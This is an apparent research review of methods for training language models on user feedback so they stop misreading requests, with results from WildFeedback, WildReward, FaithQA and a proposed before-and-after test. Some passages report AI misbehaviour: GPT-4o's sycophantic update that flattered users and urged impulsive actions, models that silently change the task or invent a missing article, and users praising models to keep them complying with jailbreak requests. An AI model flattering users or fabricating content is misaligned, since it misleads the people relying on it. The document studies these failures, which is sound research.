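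These categories don't separate misreadings from execution errors. "No, I wanted comments" corrects a misreading and "No, the company is called Hartley" corrects an execution error, but both count as pointing out an error and correcting it. In *WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024), annotators gave reasons for users' dissatisfaction, most commonly that the response needed revising or got facts wrong. A model trained on such complaints may therefore learn more about execution than about what people mean.

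Feedback helps more when it includes a correction. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) took responses to hard coding, maths and logic questions and had a model plant one error in each, such as removing a condition from a database command so that it would delete every user instead of only the inactive ones. When Qwen3-8B then tried to improve the responses, it fixed 49 per cent of the errors without feedback, 60 per cent when told only that something was wrong, 66 per cent when told what the problem was, and 81 per cent when told how to fix it. These were all errors in carrying out a request. The content of the correction may matter even more when the model has misread the request. If it rewrites a text when the person wanted an opinion on it, the rewrite may be flawless, and rereading it won't reveal the mistake.

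### Finding feedback in a conversation

Estimates of how often users give feedback vary widely. For *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi labelled every user message after the first in 34 conversations from WildChat. They found feedback in 30 of the 34 second messages and in 85 of the 86 messages from the fifth onwards. They also labelled 75 conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection from a site where people compare chatbots, but earlier researchers had chosen these because they contained feedback.

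Automatic searches of WildChat found much less feedback. Shi and colleagues used GPT-4o to search 148,715 conversations with more than one exchange, and it detected satisfaction or dissatisfaction in only 12.8 per cent. *WildReward* classed 17 per cent of follow-up messages as negative, which is also far below the hand-labelled figures. Different definitions probably explain part of the gap. Asking for labels on a graph counts as feedback under the broad definition, but a classifier for dissatisfaction may label it an ordinary new request. The 34 hand-labelled conversations are also too few to give a reliable rate.

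Classifiers miss a lot of feedback too. Liu, Zhang and Choi asked GPT-4o-mini to label conversations and compared its labels with human ones. For short extracts, they used the labels that Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend had published in 2024, and for full conversations they used their own:

| What the model saw | Feedback it found | Flagged messages that were feedback |
|---|---|---|
| A request, the response and the next message | 69.2% | 100% |
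| The full conversation | 35.9% | 61.1% |

In full conversations, the detector missed almost two thirds of the feedback, and about two fifths of the messages it flagged were not feedback. An older prompt found only 27.0 per cent of the feedback.

GPT-4o-mini is an old, small model, and newer ones may do better. *WildReward* used gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and includes a hand check of 200 of its labels. Most of the messages it marked as positive or negative were feedback. Of those it marked as neutral, about 86 per cent were new requests unrelated to the previous response, and the rest were follow-up questions about it. Even so, anyone who misses a rephrased request loses one of the clearest signs that the model misread the user.

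### Rewriting responses with the user's feedback

A stronger model can use a complaint found in a conversation to write a better response. Liu, Zhang and Choi tested this with GPT-4o-mini on requests whose original responses had drawn negative feedback. The model answered each request twice, once from the request alone and once with the original response and the user's feedback as well. A reward model then chose between the two versions.

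On LMSYS, the version written with feedback won 48 per cent of the comparisons when the reward model also received the feedback, and 19 per cent when it received only the original request. On WildChat, the figures were 44 and 9 per cent.

The low figures are easy to explain when the judge sees only the request. If a user writes "look over my letter" and later adds "I only wanted your opinion", that judge may well prefer a polished rewrite to an opinion. The results with feedback are harder to dismiss, because the judge saw the user's correction and still didn't favour the version that used it.

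Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that the judges are at fault. In their experiment with planted errors, Gemini 3 Flash fixed 95.6 per cent of the errors with feedback and 86.3 per cent without. But the judge, a stronger model called Gemini 3.1 Pro, preferred the version written without feedback in 37.8 per cent of comparisons and the version written with it in 27.2 per cent, with the rest tied. Some of these preferences were reasonable, since both versions may have fixed the error. But even when only the version written with feedback had fixed it, the judge chose that version 54.6 per cent of the time. The versions written without feedback more often contained changes of style, which seem to have influenced its choices.

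The same pattern appeared in 1,000 cases of real feedback. With feedback, Gemini 3 Flash resolved 89 per cent of the problems, up from 70 per cent, and Qwen3-8B resolved 53 per cent, up from 26 per cent. When only the version with feedback had resolved the problem, the judge preferred it in 34 per cent of Gemini's cases and 54 per cent of Qwen's.

The results on real feedback are less reliable. A language model judged whether each problem was resolved, and it agreed with a human annotator only slightly more than chance (a Cohen's kappa of 0.24, where 1 is perfect agreement, against 0.81 for the planted errors). The same model also checked whether the response followed the feedback, which favours responses generated with access to that feedback. The judge that compared the versions was given only the request, so it may have lacked the information to choose correctly. The request can in principle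 be enough to detect a missing condition in a database command, but not to determine that a particular person who wrote "look over my letter" wanted an opinion.

Liu, Zhang and Choi also trained two older models on 20,000 conversations with GPT-4o-mini's new responses. They tested them on MT-Bench, which has 80 short questions written by people, and on 500 longer real requests from WildBench. GPT-4 scored the responses. These are the results of training on WildChat:

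| Training responses | Vicuna-7B, MT-Bench | Mistral-7B, MT-Bench | Vicuna-7B, WildBench | Mistral-7B, WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Fresh responses to random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| Fresh responses to requests that drew complaints | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| Responses written with the user's feedback | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Using the feedback gave the best results on MT-Bench but the worst of the three trained results on WildBench, where Vicuna fell below its starting score. Training on LMSYS gave a similar pattern, except that Mistral did best on MT-Bench with fresh responses to random requests.

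Liu, Zhang and Choi suggest that WildBench requests already state clearly what the user wants, and that training a model to infer unspoken wishes may make it follow them less closely. A model trained this way sees the request and the corrected response, but not the message that prompted the correction. If one person asked for a pasta recipe and then said it should be vegan, the model learns to give vegan recipes to people who didn't ask for one. Biased judges could also have lowered the WildBench scores, but overcorrection of this kind would be a fault in the model itself.

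### Preference pairs and reward models from complaints

Responses that draw complaints can also serve as the worse half of a preference pair. In *WildFeedback*, GPT-4o summarised what the dissatisfied user wanted, for example concise and direct answers, and wrote a new response with this summary in its instructions. This gave 20,281 pairs, each with the new response preferred over ChatGPT's original.

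In a second version, the model being trained wrote both responses. The one it wrote with the summary was treated as the better one, and the one it wrote without the summary as the worse. This is close to training a model on its own misreadings, because the worse response is what it writes without being told what the user wanted. But the user had complained about ChatGPT's response, and the new model may not have made the same mistake. With smaller models, the response written with the summary fitted the user's wishes better only about half the time, so Shi and colleagues discarded the pairs where it didn't.

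They trained three models with supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO. For comparison, they trained others on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, with newly written responses. The table shows length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Model | Before | Own responses, WildFeedback | Own responses, UltraFeedback | GPT-4o's responses, WildFeedback | GPT-4o's responses, UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
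| Phi 3 | 24.3 | 29.0 | 27.2 | 34.9 | 32.5 |
| Llama 3 | 22.9 | 30.1 | 28.8 | 34.2 | 32.2 |
| Qwen 2 | 28.7 | 42.6 | 38.3 | 39.4 | 40.6 |

Training on UltraFeedback produced most of the same improvement, so only a small part of it can come from the users' complaints. The complaints made more difference in a test built from other users' conversations. Llama 3 trained on WildFeedback with GPT-4o's responses beat the UltraFeedback version in 45.5 per cent of comparisons and lost 38.8 per cent. When the judge also had a checklist of what the user wanted, the WildFeedback version won 50.8 per cent. This is fairly direct evidence that the training helped the model do what users wanted. However, the researchers kept only test cases whose preferences resembled those of many other users, so the test gives little evidence about people who want something unusual.

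*WildReward* uses the complaints to train a reward model instead. The researchers graded users' reactions on a scale from outright rejection to explicit satisfaction and dropped the neutral ones, which left about 186,000 examples. The reward model learned to predict the grade from the conversation and the response alone, so it can score responses to new requests, including mistakes that no user has complained about. Reward models trained on the same number of examples did better when the examples came from ten times as many users.

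They then used the reward model to train Llama-3.1-8B with DPO. In one setup, the model wrote eight new responses to each request during training, and the best and worst formed a pair. Its average score over six tests rose from 58.1 to 62.6. With pairs chosen from four responses written before training began, the average rose only to 58.6. Fresh samples may not explain the whole difference, because the number of responses also differed, but the result fits the other evidence that fresh samples help.

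This kind of reward model still predicts how users react on average, so it will favour the task most people want when a request contains no further clues.

### Self-distillation from users' follow-ups

Kleine Buening and colleagues use the follow-up message itself as the hint in self-distillation, so they need neither a reward model nor a rewritten response. They took about 20,000 conversations from the WildFeedback dataset and dropped about 6,000 that had no follow-up. The remaining 14,000 gave about 50,000 interactions, each made up of the conversation so far, a response and the user's next message.

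Four models were tested before and after training. A judging model scores responses to AlpacaEval 2.0 and to the hard maths and coding requests in ArenaHard-v2, while a program checks whether responses to IFEval follow explicit instructions, such as limits on length.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2.0 | IFEval | Hard maths and coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 37.9 → 46.1 | 81.9 → 83.2 | 9.0 → 7.8 |
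| Qwen3-8B | 49.3 → 51.9 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 14.0 → 15.5 |
| Olmo3-7B, after supervised training | 34.3 → 35.2 | 80.2 → 80.6 | 2.4 → 2.4 |
| Olmo3-7B, after DPO | 50.4 → 51.8 | 80.2 → 80.4 | 1.7 → 2.0 |

Qwen3-8B also improved at creative writing and on knowledge questions. Qwen3-4B gained most on AlpacaEval but lost 1.2 points on hard maths and coding and 0.1 points on each of the other two tests. The researchers suspect that smaller models are worse at interpreting the follow-ups.

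The WildFeedback conversations contain more complaints than usual, so Qwen3-8B was also trained on 14,000 random WildChat conversations. Its AlpacaEval score still rose to 50.7 and its IFEval score to 84.5, but its score on hard maths and coding fell from 14.0 to 13.4.

The models trained on responses written by GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, which makes the data off-policy. The training therefore lowered the probability of other models' mistakes, and some of Qwen's own misreadings may never have appeared in the data. The models must have learned something useful from the users' reactions rather than just copying better responses, because ordinary fine-tuning on the same responses cut Qwen3-4B's AlpacaEval score from 37.9 to 18.9. But AlpacaEval measures general preference and IFEval measures how well a model follows explicit instructions, so neither shows whether a model has got better at working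 out what someone left unsaid.

The method treats every relevant follow-up as information about the earlier response, even when the user has just had a new idea. In one example, the user responds to an email draft with "Rewrite in a formal, professional tone", and training lowers the probability of words such as "Hey" and "Quick". This is right if the user wanted a formal email all along, but if they wanted a friendly one and then changed their mind, training penalizes a draft that was right when the model wrote it.

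An unrelated follow-up has little effect. When a user received an email draft and then asked "What is 27\*4?", the token-level advantages were all close to zero. But Kleine Buening and colleagues sometimes saw weakly positive values after a change of subject, so a user who gives up on getting an opinion and moves on could slightly reinforce the unwanted rewrite.

### Simulated users and a reversed preference

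In separate experiments, Kleine Buening and colleagues did train models on their own responses. Qwen3-4B wrote summaries, and Qwen3-8B simulated a user who liked them concise, casual and suitable for beginners. After each summary, the simulated user replied briefly and the researchers updated Qwen3-4B. Qwen3-8B, judging by the same preferences, favoured the trained model over the original in more than 85 per cent of comparisons after 50 interactions, and in more than 95 per cent after 200. The trained model did as well as or better than the original model with the user's preferences written into its prompt.

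In another run, the user's preference switched to its opposite after 250 interactions, for example from concise and casual to detailed and professional. The model soon adapted to the new preference. In a third experiment, Qwen3-8B learned three compatible preferences one after another, over 500 interactions each, and kept the earlier ones.

The reversal is reassuring for a personal assistant because it shows that the model can drop an outdated preference. It also suggests the training changed which of several familiar styles the model used by default, rather than how it works out what a person wants. The model had only one user at a time, so it never had to decide from the request which style would suit. If two people with opposite tastes shared the model, their feedback would pull the same default in opposite directions.

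The simulated users were also unusually clear. They were instructed to comment only on their listed preferences, whereas real users mix complaints with new requests. In *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2026) used a model to identify feedback that was relevant, specific and detailed enough to act on. Such feedback appeared in 50.4 per cent of real tasks and 97.0 per cent of simulated ones. Matching the two sets for type of task hardly changed the difference.

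### Corrections that apply to one person

Much real feedback concerns one person's wishes and gives no reason to change the response for everyone. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a model to classify whether feedback should apply to all users who ask the same question, and it classified only 47.9 per cent of cases that way. A human annotator agreed with 86 per cent of the model's decisions.

Li and colleagues split each message into points and sort them by comparing them with the original request. A *fix* is something that every valid response to the request must have, such as a correct fact. A *refinement* is compatible with the request but optional, such as an analogy with cooking. Everything else, including unrelated requests and vague remarks, goes into a third group that should not change the model. When Qwen3-8B sorted the feedback from the WildReward data, 19.4 per cent of the points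 were fixes, 42.9 per cent were refinements and 37.7 per cent were in the third group.

Corrections of misreadings can be either fixes or refinements. If someone wrote "don't change anything" and the model rewrote their letter, their complaint is a fix. If they wrote "can you look over this?", a rewrite was a valid response, so "I only wanted your opinion" is a refinement. A method that learns only from fixes would ignore this refinement, while one that applies it to every request would give opinions to people who want their letters corrected.

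Li and colleagues handle fixes and refinements separately, with two small sets of added weights on the same model. The first set learns from fixes by self-distillation and writes a response. The second learns from refinements. Given only the request and that response, it either leaves the response alone or suggests changes. To do this well, it has to find evidence in the request of which refinement this person would want. That is much closer to inferring intent than learning one default for everybody is.

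They tested the parts of this design on Ministral3-14B, trained on real feedback:

| Version | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 69.7 | 66.4 |
| Fixes and refinements both change the default response | 67.6 | 64.6 |
| Refinements ignored | 67.3 | 64.3 |
| No examples of leaving a response alone | 57.6 | 64.1 |

Removing the examples in which the right choice was to change nothing caused the largest drop. Without them, the second part probably made changes that broke instructions the response had already followed. With the full method, it changed only about 13 per cent of the responses on IFEval.

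The researchers also ran the method with simulated feedback on each model's own responses. Qwen3-8B's average on held-out tasks rose from 49.2 to 55.9, compared with 49.6 for self-distillation from the whole follow-up message. A second round, with feedback on the updated model's new responses, improved the results further. But these tasks measure general quality, and the experiment doesn't show how many misreadings the second part prevented.

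Another option is to leave the model unchanged and keep a record of each person's preferences. The system in *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents* (Hao, Mehri and colleagues, 2026) stores rules such as "when coding, include type hints" and learns from the person's reactions which ones to retrieve. In tests with simulated users, it completed about as many tasks as a strong alternative and required less effort from the users. One person's correction then can't affect anyone else, but new users don't benefit from it.

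### When approval rewards the wrong response

Positive feedback is rare and can be a poor guide. In *WildReward*'s sample, only 1 per cent of follow-up messages were positive. Liu, Zhang and Choi found that requests whose responses earned praise were slightly more toxic than random ones. On LMSYS, many of these requests came from people trying to get past a model's safety training, who praised the model to encourage it to continue. Training that makes praised responses more likely would reward the model for complying with harmful requests.

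They also tried training directly on approval and disapproval with KTO, which makes responses marked good more likely and responses marked bad less likely, without needing paired responses. Vicuna's MT-Bench score hardly changed, and its WildBench score fell from 26.0 to 21.3 with LMSYS data and to 24.3 with WildChat data. Mistral improved in most cases, but much less than it did with GPT-4o-mini's responses.

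Complaints can mislead in the same way, because people also object when a model rightly refuses a request. *WildReward* found and corrected 572 such cases, about 0.3 per cent of its final dataset. With the corrections, its smaller reward model chose a refusal over a harmful response in 90.4 per cent of test pairs, up from 28.5 per cent without them. But on harmless requests, it chose a helpful response over a refusal in 72.0 per cent of pairs, down from 97.0 per cent.

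Approval can also differ from what people want when nobody intends harm. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The update made the model markedly *sycophantic*, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

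The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It did not isolate the effect of the ratings, and said that newer data and changes to memory may have contributed.

The tests before release also relied partly on users' approval. The small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it, and OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good. But none of the evaluations OpenAI used to decide on the release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released the model because of the users' reactions, and later called this the wrong decision.

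When someone asks for an opinion on a cover letter, the reply "This is excellent, send it" is pleasant to read and may well get a thumbs-up. If they wanted an honest assessment, the model has mistaken a request for criticism for a request for reassurance, and the rating rewards the misreading. The person can see an unwanted rewrite at once, but they would notice missing criticism only if they already knew the letter's faults.

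OpenAI still described user ratings as often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. It added tests for sycophancy to its release process and said it would block releases over problems with a model's behaviour even when user tests looked good. In its first account of the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and planned to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help when people come back and report what happened. But someone who sent a weak letter because the model praised it may never learn why the employer turned them down, and the only feedback on record will be the thumbs-up.

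## Tests that separate a right reading from a right answer

Researchers mostly evaluate these training methods by scoring the model's responses. Such a score combines two ways of passing:

pass rate = P(right reading) × P(pass | right reading) + P(wrong reading) × P(pass | wrong reading)

Suppose a model reads 60 per cent of requests correctly, and its answers pass for 80 per cent of those and 20 per cent of the ones it misreads. Its overall pass rate is 0.48 + 0.08, or 56 per cent. If training raises the share it reads correctly to 80 per cent and changes nothing else, the pass rate rises to 68 per cent. But better writing alone could produce the same rise, with the model misreading as often as before, if its answers now passed for 90 per cent of the requests it reads correctly and 35 per cent of the others.

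To tell these cases apart, researchers have to measure the reading separately, from the model's behaviour or from its internal activity.

### Asking for the task and the answer in separate calls

Yang and colleagues gave five open models 6,629 factual questions. In one call, the model answered the question, and a program checked its response for the reference answer or a known alias. In a fresh call, the model chose the description that best matched the requested task. The options were the intended task (such as naming a particular person), a nearby alternative (such as saying what kind of thing the answer is), and "none of these". The researchers repeated this second call six times with different wordings and option orders, and counted only the intended task as correct.

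The table combines the two measurements, as percentages of all pairs of a question and a model.

| | Answer passed | Answer failed |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the intended task | 39.2 | 56.4 |
| Chose wrongly | 1.4 | 3.0 |

In most failures, therefore, the models chose the right task but gave a wrong answer. When they chose the wrong task, they still gave a passing answer 32 per cent of the time. On FreebaseQA, a set of trivia questions, that figure was 72 per cent.

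These shares are close to the overall pass rates, which were about 40 per cent on all the questions and 76 per cent on FreebaseQA, so choosing the wrong task hardly lowered a model's chance of passing. Perhaps many misreadings do no harm, because a response about an architect's profession may also mention the architect's name. But some of the wrong choices probably weren't misreadings. Nemotron, the model with the most errors, chose wrongly 24.5 per cent of the time when the intended task came last in the list, but only 3 to 5 per cent when it came first or second. The two calls were also separate, so a model may have read the question differently in each.

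Yang and colleagues also checked whether the choices matched what the models did. A judging model, which wasn't given the intended task, sorted 25,336 responses from four of the models by the task they carried out. On average, models had chosen the wrong description 3.4 per cent of the time when their response did the intended task, and 12.7 per cent of the time when it did the alternative. The choices therefore contain some information about how models read requests, but they are much less reliable for a single request. In a smaller test, where models picked an operation in a fixed interface, the choices predicted the operation slightly worse than assuming that every model would pick the intended one.

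In another experiment, the researchers had a language model reword 1,579 questions, usually by adding a line that stated what kind of output the question called for. Wrong choices of task fell from 4.16 to 2.31 per cent, while wrong answers fell only from 59.3 to 58.3 per cent. The experiment changed only the messages, but if training had improved the models' reading by the same amount, their scores on a benchmark of final answers would barely have changed.

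In *Paved with True Intents*, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) trained safety classifiers, which decide whether a request is harmful, to state the user's intent before giving a verdict. To collect negative examples, they sampled intents from the model, discarded the accompanying verdicts, and had the model give a new verdict for each intent, so that each verdict followed from a known reading. The negative examples included cases where a wrong intent led to a wrong verdict, and cases where the verdict was right but the intent misstated what the user wanted.

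DPO on these errors worked better than supervised training, and directly rewarding accurate intents gave the best average results on five outside benchmarks. This is encouraging evidence for training a model on its own misreadings, but the benchmarks score verdicts, so they have the same weakness as other answer scores. The method also needs people to write down the true intent of each request, and a judge to compare intents. The judging model agreed with an expert on 74 of 100 decisions to accept or reject an intent, and two people agreed on 80.

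### Changing the wording and changing the intent

Kunievsky and Evans (2026), in *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs*, define understanding by how responses vary, so the model never has to say how it reads a request. Let π(· | p) be the probabilities that a model gives to all possible responses to a prompt p. The model understands intent if two conditions hold for every pair of prompts p and q:

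- *Consistency*: if p and q express the same intent, then π(· | p) = π(· | q).
- *Sensitivity*: if p and q express different intents, then π(· | p) ≠ π(· | q).

Exact equality is too strict in practice, because a harmless change of wording may make "3" more likely than "three". A weaker test compares only the aspect of the response that matters, such as the number it gives, and allows small differences.

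To measure how close a model comes, they collect many responses to different wordings of different intents, turn each response into a number and divide up the variance:

intent share = variance between the average responses to different intents / total variance

wording share = variance between the average responses to different wordings of one intent, averaged over intents / total variance

remainder = variance among repeated responses to the same prompt, averaged over prompts / total variance

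The shares add up to 1. A model that understands intent should have a high intent share and a wording share near zero.

In this example, two people want edits to a cover letter and write "Look over my letter and change whatever you like" and "Please improve my letter". Two others want an opinion and write "Look over my letter, I sent it yesterday" and "What do you think of my letter?" A response scores 1 if it edits the letter and 0 if it doesn't. The first four columns of numbers show how often four invented models edit.

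| Model | "Look over… change whatever you like" | "Please improve…" | "Look over… I sent it yesterday" | "What do you think…" | Intent share | Wording share | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 90% | 90% | 90% | 10% | 19% | 38% | 43% |
| After suppression | 10% | 90% | 10% | 10% | 19% | 38% | 43% |
| After repair | 90% | 90% | 10% | 10% | 64% | 0% | 36% |
| Reads both intents backwards | 10% | 10% | 90% | 90% | 64% | 0% | 36% |

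Before training, the model edits 70 per cent of the time overall, so the total variance is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The average edit rates for the two intents are 0.9 and 0.5, which have a variance of 0.04. Wording makes no difference among people who want edits. Among those who want an opinion, the rates of 0.9 and 0.1 for the different wordings have a variance of 0.16, so the variance due to wording averages 0.08 across both intents. The remaining 0.09 comes from randomness in repeated responses.

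Suppression and repair both cut unwanted edits from 90 to 10 per cent for the person who has already sent the letter. The division of the variance distinguishes them, because suppression only moves the model's mistake from one person who writes "look over" to another, which leaves all three shares unchanged.

The last row shows the main limitation. A model that edits for everyone who wants an opinion, and gives opinions to everyone who wants edits, scores as well as the repaired one, because the definition requires different responses to different intents but not the right ones. Kunievsky and Evans intend this because they want to measure consistency separately from correctness. They suggest applying the same division to whether responses are correct. A test of repair needs to measure both consistency and correctness.

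Their experiment used questions that call for a rough estimate, such as how many bicycles cross a city's main bridge per hour. They wrote 24 questions in each of five areas, with 12 versions of each question (in the morning, in the evening and so on). GPT-4.1 produced ten wordings of each question by translating it through other languages and back into English. Five models then gave 25 responses to every combination.

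The intent share was about 20 per cent for the two smaller models, Llama 3B and 8B, and about 50 per cent for the three larger ones, Llama 70B and Gemma 12B and 27B. The larger models were also more sensitive to wording. Individual questions varied far more, as three of the researchers' examples show:

| Model and question | Intent share | Wording share | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B, bicycles crossing a bridge | 3% | 4% | 93% |
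| Llama 70B, time spent waiting each day | 76% | 14% | 9% |
| Gemma 27B, a city department's monthly hours on event coordination | 16% | 69% | 14% |

In the last example, some wordings of the same question drew estimates of around 40 hours and others drew estimates above 100.

This experiment defines "intent" broadly. Asking about bicycles in the morning and in the evening counts as two intents, although both questions ask for an estimate. A high intent share therefore shows that a model noticed a detail, which is easier than working out whether someone wants an opinion or a rewrite. A low share can come from ignorance, since a model that knows nothing about bicycle traffic will guess much the same at any hour. The wording share may be slightly too high, because two people who checked a sample of the rewordings judged that 5 and 9 per cent of them, respectively, had changed the meaning.

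### Requests with a missing document

Some requests have a right response that few models give. *Beyond Facts* (Hao, Yu and You, 2025) introduces FaithQA, a benchmark of 20,068 requests built around *intent hallucination*, in which a model leaves out part of a request or responds to something that isn't in it.

To test for omissions, researchers wrote factual questions and creative tasks with several conditions. When they asked for three Spanish explorers who had sailed around the globe, GPT-4o included Magellan, who was born in Portugal. Such a response may well pass a fact-check. On the factual questions, 30 to 64 per cent of GPT-4o's imperfect responses contained no factual errors, depending on the topic and the number of conditions.

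The test for misinterpretation used tasks that depend on three texts, with one of the texts removed. For example, a model might have to judge how well a response answers a question based on an article, without being given the article. The model should notice that the text is missing and either ask for it or decline. The table gives the share of fully correct responses on three such tasks for four of the seven models, and the average score (0 to 10) on the last task.

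| Model | Judging a response | Relating three articles | Summarising three articles | Summarising: average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9% | 12% | 6% | 7.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 29% | 15% | 9% | 7.9 |
| Llama 3 70B | 7% | 7% | 4% | 7.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 23% | 22% | 11% | 6.1 |

The seven models gave fully correct responses only 4 to 29 per cent of the time. Some models changed the task without saying so, for example from judging how well a response answered the question to judging how well it summarised the article. Others made up the missing article, and sometimes said it was hypothetical.

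The average scores don't show most of this. Hao and colleagues split each request into conditions, weight them 3, 2 or 1 by importance, and score the weighted share that a response satisfies. With three conditions of weight 3 and one of weight 2, a response that fails only one of the weight 3 conditions still scores 8/11, or 7.3 out of 10. Mistral 7B, by far the weakest writer of the four models, had the lowest average score on the summaries but the highest number of fully correct responses. If training made a model better at summarising the two articles it had, its average could rise even if it still invented the third.

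FaithQA doesn't separate misreadings from execution errors. One task asks for a poem with exactly seven words in every line, and a model can understand that and still miscount. In the factual questions, models often warned that their answers might not meet all the conditions, so they had probably read the request correctly. The tasks with missing texts are better evidence of misreading, but even there a model that calls its article hypothetical has noticed that the text is missing. All the models date from 2024 or earlier and none is a reasoning model, so newer ones may do much better.

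### A test before and after training

These methods suggest how to test whether training on misreadings has repaired them. Suppose the training penalised unwanted rewrites after people asked a model to "look over" their cover letters. Researchers would keep a copy of the model from before the training and give both versions the same four kinds of new request:

- *New wordings*: "Could you cast an eye over my cover letter? I've already sent it."
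- *New subjects*: "Can you look over my wedding speech? I'm on in five minutes."
- *Minimal pairs with opposite intents*: "Can you look over my letter? I sent it yesterday" and "Can you look over my letter? I'm sending it tomorrow, so fix whatever you like."
- *Requests for which the penalised response is now right*: "Look over my letter and send me back a better version."

The letter should stay the same within a pair. *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* (2026) uses this kind of control on multiple-choice, sentiment and maths questions. Only the opening instruction changes, so any change in the model's behaviour must come from it. The pairs can follow the design of *PairPref* (2026), which keeps a user's standing preference and request fixed and changes only the situation, so that the preference should guide the answer in one case but not in the other. One of its four candidate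 replies does an unrelated task, to catch models that set a preference aside without doing what the user asked. A response that avoids rewriting the letter by summarising it should fail in the same way.

For the last kind of request, researchers can take a rewrite that the training penalised and write a request that it fits. They can then compare the probability that the model assigns to that rewrite before and after the training. They need the earlier probability because the model may have had trouble with such requests all along. *Inverse IFEval* (2025) reports that models often fail when an instruction goes against their trained habits, for instance when it forbids bullet points.

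Repair and suppression predict different results:

| Requests | Repair | Suppression |
|---|---|---|
| New wordings | The intended task becomes more common | The old misreading returns, or another replaces it |
| New subjects | The intended task becomes more common | Little change, or fewer edits for everyone, including people who want them |
| Minimal pairs | The model gets both halves right more often | One half improves and the other gets worse |
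| Penalised response now right | The response stays as likely as before, or becomes more likely | The response becomes rarer |

A minimal pair should count as correct only when the model gets both halves right. Suppose that before training the model edits 90 per cent of letters, whatever the person wants, and gives an opinion on the rest. It satisfies 90 per cent of the people who want edits and 10 per cent of those who want an opinion, so it gets both halves right in 9 per cent of pairs. If training simply reduces editing to 10 per cent, the first two figures swap and the score for pairs is still 9 per cent. If the model learns to tell the two kinds of people apart and satisfies 90 per cent of each, the score rises to 81 per cent. A benchmark containing only people who want an opinion would show a rise from 10 to 90 per cent in both cases.

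A judge should sort the responses by the task they do, without knowing which version of the model wrote them, and grade their quality separately. In another call, the model should choose the intended task from a list. Every option should appear equally often in each position because of the effect Yang and colleagues found with Nemotron.

Researchers should count clarifying questions separately. The example requests contain enough information to act on, so the test should also include some that don't, to check whether the model asks only when it should.

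A third copy of the model, trained only on good responses, would show what the negative examples contributed. It would also help if people who hadn't seen the training data wrote the test requests and recorded beforehand what they wanted, since rules that merely fit the training requests are less likely to fit theirs.

### The closest existing experiments

A limited search of preprints found no study that ran all four parts of this test before and after training on misreadings. Yoon and colleagues' experiment with negated questions comes fairly close, because it tested new questions and other datasets and showed that a fixed rule was behind a high average score. But its questions expressed negation in only a few ways.

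*Bidirectional Preference Synthesis* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) covers the case where a change in the request makes a wrong response right. Wang and colleagues collected responses from Qwen3-4B that missed part of a request but would have suited a slightly different one, such as a good answer with three bullet points when the user asked for two. An ordinary preference pair ranks a corrected version above the original response. They also had Gemini 3.1 Pro write a new request that the original response did fit, and added a second pair with the ranking reversed. They trained with DPO on 1,443 ordinary pairs and 282 reversed ones.

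On held-out examples, training raised the share of reversed pairs ranked correctly from 6.8 to 62.3 per cent, while rankings under the original requests stayed about as accurate. Random guessing would give 50 per cent, so the score before training shows that the response that was wrong for the original request was nearly always ranked lower, even under a request that it fitted. After training, this still happened in more than a third of pairs.

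Wang and colleagues also compared the trained model with one trained only on the ordinary pairs, using conversations in eight languages with instructions spread over three turns:

| Training | First turn | Second turn | Third turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.7 | 78.1 | 69.5 |
| Ordinary pairs only | 87.2 | 75.8 | 66.1 |
| Ordinary and reversed pairs | 87.9 | 79.2 | 70.5 |

Training on the ordinary pairs alone improved the model's performance on the first turn but worsened it on the later two. Training on both the ordinary and reversed pairs improved it on all three. This fits the idea that a model learns more from a mistake when training also includes a case where the same response would have been right.

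The evidence about misreadings is indirect, though. Many of the failures were in format, length or required keywords, and a model that writes three bullet points instead of two has usually understood the task. The main test also only ranks two existing responses, so it doesn't show which one the model would write. Gemini helped build both the training pairs and the test pairs, although the researchers found a similar shift on pairs built with another model, Kimi K2.6. A direct test would apply the same reversal to responses that did the wrong task, by pairing the unwanted rewrite of a cover letter with a request from someone who wants a rewrite.

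## Measurements inside the model

When a model rewrites a cover letter for someone who wanted an opinion, the response doesn't show whether the model misread the request or inferred what the person wanted and rewrote the letter anyway. The difference matters for training, because penalties in maths worked well when they brought out an ability the model already had. Researchers with access to the model's internal activity can look there for a representation of what the person wanted.

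### Probes and steering

A language model processes text in layers, often several dozen. At each layer it computes a *hidden state* for every token, a list of typically a few thousand numbers. The hidden state at the last token before the response is especially useful because the model uses it to predict the first word of the response.

A *probe* is a simple classifier that researchers train to read one piece of information from a hidden state h. It usually computes

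score = w · h + b

Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b so that the score is positive for one kind of message, such as letters sent for an opinion, and negative for another. If the probe then sorts new messages correctly, the hidden states contain the information in a form that is easy to extract.

*Steering* changes the hidden state while the model is writing. Researchers choose a direction d, which is a list of numbers as long as h, and add a multiple of it:

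h → h + α × d

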